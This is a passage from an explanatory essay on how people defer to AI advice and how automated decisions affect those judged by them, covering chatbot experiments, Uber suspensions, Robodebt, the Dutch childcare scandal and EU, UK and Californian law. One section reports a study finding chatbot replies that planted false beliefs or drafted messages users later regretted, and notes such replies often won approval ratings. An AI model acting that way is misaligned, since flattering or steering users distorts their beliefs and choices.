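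In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

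The figure of 80% exaggerates how many people the chatbot misled, because people often come up with the same wrong answers themselves. People working alone gave wrong answers more than half the time. Setting the chatbot to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14 points across all the questions, and people consulted it on 53% of them. If it made no difference to the rest, then by a rough calculation it turned about 27 of every 100 answers for which people consulted it from right to wrong.

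People checked more carefully when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20% for the other participants, but still adopted more than half. So at least some of them had already been able to catch its mistakes, though the feedback may also have taught them not to trust it.

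Shaw and Nave think deference can be rational. Even with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, people in the first experiment averaged about 51% correct, five points better than people working alone. Copying a chatbot that is nearly always right would improve accuracy much more. The extra confidence is more troubling, because people who feel surer of a chatbot's answer have less reason to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Admitting that she doesn't know often leads a doctor to order another test or call a colleague.

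These experiments show that people often don't work out their own answer when one is offered. But each lasted a single session, so they can't show that the habit of working out answers weakens over months or years. Their results give a small sign that it doesn't weaken immediately. In the later experiments, everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question. Participants without a time limit or bonus got that question right 47% of the time in the second experiment and 42% in the third, close to the 46% for people in the first experiment who never had the chatbot.

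### Letting a chatbot judge what matters

A person may never find out that she copied a judgment she doesn't share, whereas she can find out later that she copied a wrong answer in arithmetic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such copied judgments in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

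They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to rank economic needs above the environment when she doesn't really believe that. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

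A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a user handing moral judgments over to the chatbot. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

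In many of the worrying conversations, users either asked what to say to a partner, received a complete message and sent it unchanged, or asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted the AI's verdict that their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users usually asked for these judgments and seldom argued with them.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some of the users who acted against their values had sent messages the chatbot drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but they could have confirmed one only if the user had recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation.

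In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still thought it was true. Training a chatbot to please its users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues found that one preference model, which scores draft replies during training, did little to encourage or discourage disempowering replies.

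In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started rating it.

Other Claude models classified the conversations. More than 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test. A bigger limitation is that the researchers saw each conversation by itself. They could not follow anyone over a year to see whether she trusted her own values less, or tell whether the most dependent users were already struggling to make decisions. Asking for advice doesn't have to weaken anyone. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that are not true to the person's values. The courier may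 ask a chatbot about her loan, hear the case for staying an employee, and realise from her disappointment that she wants the van.

### Skills people can afford to lose

People have always lost some skills to tools and gained others. Sharma and colleagues do not think a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars and gains GPS has lost any power. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the Polish doctors. They call the change *skill reallocation*. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor might spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about what she finds. The researchers compare this to using calculators and autopilot.

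The Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else, so that gain is only a possibility. The autopilot comparison can also support the worry about lost skills. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* questions the calculator comparison too, arguing that calculators and search engines left the reasoning to the student, while a chatbot can take it over.

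Losing a skill matters most if somebody still needs it to check the tool or to act when the tool fails. By this test, people can safely lose long division. A person who can see that 19 × 21 must be about 400 will notice a misplaced decimal point, and if the calculator breaks, she can use her phone. She does still need to be able to estimate.

Doctors still need to be able to find polyps themselves. The software can mark only polyps that the camera shows, and it misses some of those. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says a cyber-attack or computer failure could suddenly leave doctors without the software.

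How much the loss costs patients depends on how often the software is running and how well doctors do with it. If it runs in a share *s* of examinations, the average detection rate is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*

where *a* is the rate with the software and *u* is the rate without it. Suppose the Polish doctors' unaided rate has fallen to 22.4% for good. The table shows how often the software would have to run to bring the average back to the old 28.4%. It uses an average gain of 8.1 points, from a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite.

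| Detection rate with the software | Share of examinations needed |
|---|---|
| 36.5% (the old unaided rate plus 8.1 points) | 43% |
| 30.5% (the new unaided rate plus 8.1 points) | 74% |
| 25.3% (the rate the Polish centres recorded) | Even 100% is not enough |

A hospital with reliable computers could accept some deskilling if its doctors did much better with the software than they used to do alone. If they did no better, any loss of unaided skill would leave patients worse off. To find out, the hospital has to record results with the software separately from results without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with regular practice with the software switched off.

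A bank, by contrast, may lose little if its loan officer can no longer predict defaults herself. A statistician can check the credit scores by counting defaults, and if the software breaks down, the courier can probably wait a day. But the bank still needs an officer who is in the habit of looking for facts that aren't in its default figures, such as the new contract this courier signed last week.

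The courier can't delegate checking her own values in the same way. A chatbot may know far more than she does about interest rates and van prices, and a friend may notice when she is fooling herself. But if she can no longer tell whether the chatbot's advice fits what she wants from her life, nobody else can reliably tell her, and the answer isn't in any record of past borrowers.

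## What happens to the people a system decides about?

A courier may know what she wants and still need a bank to lend her the money for it. If a program rejects her application, her power depends on what she can do next. She may be able to find out that software made the decision and which facts it used, explain what those facts leave out, and appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. Or she may be able to go to another bank.

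Applying to another bank helps a rejected borrower only if that bank decides differently. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one in five good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, fewer than one in a hundred good borrowers will be refused by all three. If the banks all buy the same credit score and use the same cut-off, one in five will be refused by all three. People who claim welfare benefits usually have nowhere else to go, because only one agency pays them.

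Ji argues that oversight focused only on the official leaves out the person being judged. Even if a conscientious official reviews every file, the people in those files may never learn what they are supposed to have done.

### Uber drivers locked out of the app

Uber drivers get their passengers through an app, so a driver stops earning from Uber as soon as the company deactivates their account. According to the Dutch data protection authority, software deactivated accounts between 2018 and 2022 without anyone looking at the case first. Suspected fraud led to a temporary suspension. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the examples of taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low passenger ratings could also lead to a temporary suspension, and to permanent removal if they stayed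 low.

In France, 171 Uber drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two fines from the same complaint, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber another €824.99 million, the second-largest penalty yet under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It found that Uber had broken the law's ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and had told drivers too little about how it made those decisions.

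Uber rejects much of this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that a person reviewed such cases before any permanent removal. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber adds in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) that it dropped the policies years ago and that drivers can appeal. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

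The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for removal, and leaves out drivers whom Uber suspended temporarily. The regulator has not published its own count, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many drivers lost income or how many had done nothing wrong. The size of the fine doesn't show this either, because the regulator based it on Uber's turnover. The fine was just under 2% of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion, and the law allows up to 4%.

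Uber has appealed the regulator's decision in the drivers' favour. No court had made a final ruling by 8 October 2026, six years after the complaint, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A court could still accept Uber's account of the permanent removals, or reduce the fine. Drivers will have to seek compensation separately, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action.

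Another group of drivers sued Uber and a rival, Ola Cabs. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them. Turner (2023) reports that the court dismissed Uber's human reviews as little more than "a purely symbolic act". According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court also held that trade secrets do not justify withholding information that drivers need to understand a decision. Uber had to tell them which factors it had considered and how much weight it had given each.

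A driver accused only of "fraud" can do little except deny it. If Uber tells him that the software flagged a four-kilometre detour on 3 March, he can show that the road was closed that day. The drivers won the right to an explanation in court, but Uber did not give them one. They had to go back to court, which ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*).

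### A debt calculated from an average

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple rule, not machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains that the scheme compared records of fortnightly payments by Centrelink, the welfare agency, with tax office records of annual income. To make the two comparable, the scheme spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights.

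Suppose a woman earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then gives up work to study and claims a student benefit. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,200 | $0 |
| Earnings the scheme assumed | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $500 |
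| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | None claimed | $300 |

She earned $15,600 over the year, an average of $600 a fortnight. Someone earning $600 a fortnight should get only $300 in benefit, so the scheme bills her $200 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, a total of $2,600. She owes nothing, because the rule treats half her wages as if she earned them in months when she had none. Both sets of records are accurate and she reported her earnings honestly. Avoiding the mistake required somebody to ask when she earned the money.

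Deanna Amato's case was similar. She had worked full-time for six months before becoming a student, and the government billed her for A$2,754. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) reports that Centrelink sent eight letters to her old address. When she did not reply, the government added a penalty fee, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She found out about the debt only after the government had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87 to pay it.

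Few people on benefits earn the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, examines recipients who had some income. Fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Among people whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over $200 a fortnight above or below their average. The agency may still have overpaid some of these people, but it could not tell which ones from an average.

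Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the Robodebt scheme reversed the burden of proof, leaving recipients to show that they did not owe the money. The letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and for some periods they did not include a phone number. Recipients had to upload payslips and bank statements, and the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so somebody who had thrown away five-year-old payslips could be unable to disprove a debt they did not owe.

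In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also called automation's removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

But people chose the rule, and a caseworker told to divide annual income by 26 would have sent Amato the same bill. Automation increased the scale, because the agency no longer had to pay someone to investigate each discrepancy before demanding money. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The officials who ran it gained power over claimants, and the staff who might have spotted the mistakes no longer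 took part in the decision.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies to say in plain language when they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can check them. It also recommended that Centrelink's parent agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. A tribunal can cancel one person's debt while the agency keeps sending the same letter to everyone else, so the Commission wanted the tribunal to publish its important welfare rulings and the agency to bring them to senior officials' attention.

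Amato's test case affected other people's debts as well as her own. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated from averaged income, and the scheme ended. Compensation has taken far longer. Under a first settlement, the government paid about A$112 million in 2022. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that about 400,000 people shared it, that 54% of them got less than A$300, and that a quarter got less than A$50.

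The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, giving victims another A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the law firm handling the claims expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Anyone who missed the registration deadline gets nothing from this settlement, so compensation also depended on people seeing a notice and acting in time. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

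### Risk scores and harsh rules in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay years of benefits. Both software and people contributed to this.

The software helped choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the authority used from 2013 to score benefit applications for risk. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them the reasons for the scores. This review may have done little to protect the parents, because an official who sees a high score and no reason for it may assume that something is wrong and keep looking until she finds a mistake.

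The law and the officials who applied it determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, for example, a parent who received €12,000 towards childcare but could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share would have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Officials also acted against some families without using the risk model. In 2014 they stopped benefits for families who used one childminding agency before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on the case, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, concerned 232 families.

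A model without the nationality indicator would have spread the investigations more fairly, but under the same rules it would still have helped ruin people over small errors. Under a milder law, a biased model would still have singled out foreign parents for questions and paperwork, which is wrong, but they might not have lost their homes. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, legislators, officials and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

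### Job interviews with an AI

Automation can also give people a better chance to make their case. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standard test, then decided whom to hire.

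Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer (about 9.7% got one, instead of 8.7%). They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, and those who spoke to the AI were roughly half as likely to report gender discrimination.

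In the transcripts, the AI interviews drew out more of the information that recruiters use to choose, which may explain why offers increased. The AI probably did so by covering the relevant topics more consistently. A loan applicant whose officer is in a hurry could benefit in the same way if software included a question about any new contracts she had signed.

About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and about 7% of the interviews had technical problems. If the employers had a fixed number of vacancies, some of the extra offers may have replaced offers to applicants interviewed by people. The trial covered entry-level jobs at one recruitment company. Applicants got a better hearing before the decision, but those who were rejected got no new way to learn why or to appeal. Applicants knew that they were talking to an AI, and many could choose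 a person instead.

### Criminal records sealed by default

Pennsylvania has used a simple automated rule to seal old criminal records for people who would otherwise have had to apply. A criminal record can keep someone out of a job or a flat for decades, even if the charge never led to a conviction. Many American states allow old records to be sealed or erased, but people usually have to petition a court. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan cleared their records within five years of becoming eligible. Many did not know they could apply, or could not manage the forms and fees.

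Under its Clean Slate Act of 2018, Pennsylvania had computers search court records each month and send a list of eligible cases to be sealed. Within about a year of the first searches in 2019, the state had sealed records for more than a million people. Legislators still decided who benefited. The original law excluded people who owed court fines, who were often the poorest, and legislators relaxed that condition in 2020.

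This rule is no more sophisticated than Robodebt's. But Pennsylvania seals a person's old criminal record without them having to do anything, whereas people who did nothing about a Robodebt letter ended up with a debt. Anyone the Pennsylvania system overlooks can still file a petition, as everyone had to before. The people least likely to respond to an official letter did worst under Robodebt and have the most to gain from automatic sealing.

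### Who pays while an appeal is pending?

A right to appeal helps people less if they are harmed before the appeal is decided. A driver who normally takes home €120 a day loses that much if Uber reverses a wrongful suspension the next day, and €3,600 if it takes a month. By then he may also have missed a car payment. But if Uber waits for a review before suspending anyone, a driver who is cheating can keep doing so until the review is finished.

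The right choice depends on how often the software's flags are correct. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged driver is committing fraud, *F* the cost of a day of fraud and *W* the cost of a day's wrongful suspension. By the same reasoning as the bank's cut-off for loans, suspending first does less harm when *p* is above

*W*/(*F* + *W*)

In an invented example, a day of fraud costs Uber €50 in refunds, and a day's wrongful suspension costs the driver €120 and Uber €30 in lost commission. If *W* includes both losses, it is €150, and Uber should suspend first only when at least 75% of flags are correct. If Uber counts only its own €30, the threshold falls to 37.5%. Uber would therefore accept a system whose flags are right half the time, although a neutral observer would find it far too unreliable. This can happen without malice, because Uber pays for the fraud it fails to stop but drivers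 bear most of the cost of wrongful suspensions.

This also suggests treating fraud and ratings differently. A company may need to stop a driver the same day if he is stealing from passengers. Low ratings build up over weeks or months, so the company loses little by having someone review the case and hear from the driver before it ends his livelihood.

Centrelink had even less reason to hurry. The supposed overpayments were already years old, so before sending a bill it could have asked employers when they had paid the person. It could also have waited for the person to reply before taking their tax refund. Recovering genuine debts would have taken longer and cost more, but nobody would have lost a refund over a debt they had never heard of.

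People can't use a right they don't know about. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority found nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that an agency made few mistakes, because it may have told few people how to complain.

### Choices that an appeal can't restore

Ji's concern extends beyond appeals to the worry that AI can make *drifting* look like *opting*. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used *opting* for big decisions that change a person's life, are hard to reverse, and mean giving up another life the person might have led. Someone who opts confronts the decision and makes it her own, while someone who drifts ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. When a system ranks the paths or classifies the person, she follows the recommendation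 or fails to appeal, and everyone else thinks she has chosen.

Paying a debt can be mistaken for agreeing that it is owed. A Robodebt recipient who paid because she assumed the government must be right looked the same in the agency's accounts as someone who had checked the figures and agreed with them.

Researchers on *recourse* already try to tell people who are refused what they could change to get a different decision. A bank might tell the courier that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $4,000 more. Ji accepts that this helps but says it comes too late, because somebody else has already decided what counts as success. In Australia, recipients could dispute their own debts by sending in payslips, but it took a test case to defeat the averaging.

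Even a successful challenge may not return what the person has lost. A driver who sold his car during a suspension can't start work the day Uber restores his account. Ji therefore proposes *counterfactual reparation*, under which institutions would try to restore the options their systems closed off. They would keep records of the assumptions behind each recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to the path they had been on. For the driver, this might mean getting back his old rating and priority for trips as well as his lost earnings.

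The proposal is much harder to carry out than an ordinary appeal. Ji's argument is philosophical and gives no way to measure a lost alternative, and nobody can be sure what the courier would have earned with a van she never bought. A human loan officer who refuses her on a hunch does just as much damage and may leave no record for her to challenge.

Institutions also cannot neglect the operator to focus on the person being judged. A suspended driver with a perfect explanation still needs someone at Uber who will read it, understand what the software did, and have the authority to reactivate his account.

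## What human involvement does the law require?

When someone complains that software made a decision, the company can point to an employee who approved it. Uber did this when drivers sued it in Amsterdam, but the court called the employees' reviews little more than symbolic. Any law that requires a person to take part in a decision therefore has to specify how much that person must do.

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive made this protection a general right, and Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, now contains that right.

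### When software may decide alone

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Most online advertising falls outside Article 22.

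The bank can still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the courier, if a law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. When the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, she can ask for a person to intervene, and she can give her side and contest the result. When an organisation relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A welfare agency will often rely on a law, so claimants' safeguards depend on what legislators wrote. An automated decision can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

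In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's national data protection authorities, interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions. Under this interpretation, a company that makes a prohibited decision breaks the law even if nobody complains. Because the article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, it could also mean that a company may automate freely until somebody objects, but the Working Party rejected that reading.

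### What counts as a person deciding

Because Article 22 covers only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Under the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful, and a token review does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

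A loan officer who approves every score fails this test if they don't read the files, but may pass if they read each one and agree with the score. A regulator would need evidence such as how long the officer spent on each file to tell which occurred.

Loans raise a further problem because often a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank decides whether to lend. The bureau could say that it decided nothing, and the bank could say that a person made the decision. On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22 as well as lenders.

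Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this can be so even if the bank's employee has the power to decide otherwise. The court considered the whole process of granting a loan as well as who was formally responsible, looking for what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

The threshold for "strong" reliance is unclear, and the rate at which decisions match a score can be a misleading measure. If a bank's decisions match the score in 95% of cases, its officers may be copying the score or reaching the same answers from the applicants' accounts. The Dane County bail trial showed that people often agree with a tool whose advice they haven't seen. A rejected borrower can't run such a trial to find out how much the score mattered. She has a better chance of showing strong reliance if the bank has a written rule, such as one requiring officers to refuse anyone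 with a risk above 8%.

### What the person can find out

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about its expected consequences. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must take that claim to a regulator or a court. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

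An explanation can help the courier correct a factual mistake, as it could help a suspended Uber driver. But if her score fell because she did miss a payment in March, the explanation gives her no say in how much a missed payment counts.

### An unfinished reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text states when a company may leave decisions solely to software and drops the wording about a right not to be subject to such decisions. It would also loosen the contract exception. At present, a borrower can argue that the bank does not need to automate because a loan officer could decide just as well. Under the proposal, the bank could use the exception even if a person could have made the decision.

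EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also had doubts. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that seemed to keep the article's structure. The June draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions.

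The governments were less protective of the loan officer. The preamble to the Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), says that a company may automate a decision even if a person could make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one, but it would not have to compare them with a human decision.

A proposed change to people's right to see their data could matter as much. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision by asking a company for the data it holds on them. The Commission's proposal would let a company refuse such a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might say this of a driver who wants his records to fight a suspension. Uber drivers have used these requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki (2026),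 in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken workers' data rights. The Council's June draft is narrower and requires the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right.

None of these changes is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies. The Council of the EU announced its final position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

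### Britain moves the protection to after the decision

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. A British company no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision, unless the decision involves sensitive data. It must instead tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new articles apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", so the regulators' test is now part of the statute.

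The courier might hardly notice the difference, because a bank in the EU would probably rely on the contract exception, which would give her much the same rights as she would have in Britain. The change matters more when a program rejects someone's job application. An employer in the EU may struggle to show that it needed software to reject applicants, whereas one in Britain can use the software as long as it tells applicants and gives them a way to object. If few rejected applicants ask for a review, the program's decision stands for most of them.

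### The AI Act and the duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include many that companies and agencies use for credit scoring, education and public services. The European Commission estimated that high-risk systems make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank that buys a scoring system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

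Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, but they criticise this one for requiring awareness of the bias rather than a reduction in it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere obligation to inform. A vendor could print a warning in the manual, which would tell the loan officer about automation bias but leave her with the same sixty files to review.

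How much she defers to the system depends on her workload, her training and whether she has to answer for her decisions. The vendor controls little of this. The bank controls much more, but Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers like the bank, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Articles 14 and 26 together and hold deployers responsible for it as well.

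Even then, automation bias would be hard to prove. If the officer wrongly refuses the courier, that single decision rarely shows whether she deferred to the score or weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the officer's working conditions and when she signed each file.

Sometimes people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor says its hiring software selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably think the process was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed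 percentages. If nobody can say whether the software's selection was wrong, it is hard to blame the overseer for accepting it.

The Act also does not cover the opposite bias, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that vendors may therefore design systems that encourage too many overrides. When the software is more accurate than the person, as in the experiment with fake hotel reviews, this would lead to more wrong decisions, some of which would harm people like the courier. Lawmakers may have accepted these errors in order to let people make the final decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the latest research.

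One exception to these duties covers certain software that is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review, such as a program that looks for anomalies in exam marks a teacher has already given. The provider decides whether the exception applies, and no authority checks this decision before the product goes on sale. But a teacher may still change a fair mark just because the program flagged it, which is the bias Article 14 describes.

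The high-risk duties do not apply yet. For systems that are not part of regulated products, they were due to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the EU agreed on a separate set of amendments in time, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports that the EU had agreed on the amendments by mid-July. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027.

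A bank that follows the AI Act could still break Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank officer's decision can still count as automated if it draws strongly on the score, even if she is well trained and understands automation bias.

### Sole and primary reliance in California

California's SB 947 restricts how employers use software to discipline or dismiss employees, and it distinguishes between degrees of reliance on that software. Before it passed, Sen. McNerney's office described it as the first such law in the United States. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The duties in this table come from the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

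| How far the employer relies on the software | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Solely | Nothing makes this lawful |
| Primarily | Have a person corroborate the output, give the employee written notice, and describe the employee's own data on request |
| Less than primarily | None of these duties applies |

Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as too slow and recommends firing him. If the employer relies primarily on that recommendation, a person must check it against the data behind it or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the employer fires him, it must at the same time tell him that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the output, and whom he can contact.

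This check can fail because the reviewer may use the same data as the software. Robodebt bills could be wrong even when the records behind them were accurate. Similarly, the warehouse's records could correctly show that the worker scanned few parcels but not that his scanner was broken. A reviewer who asked him would find out, but the law does not require her to ask. It also does not give him a right to have the employer reconsider.

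SB 947 does not define "solely" or "primarily". If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two managers' opinions 30% each, the score is the biggest single factor but counts for less than half of the decision. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the employer relied primarily on the score.

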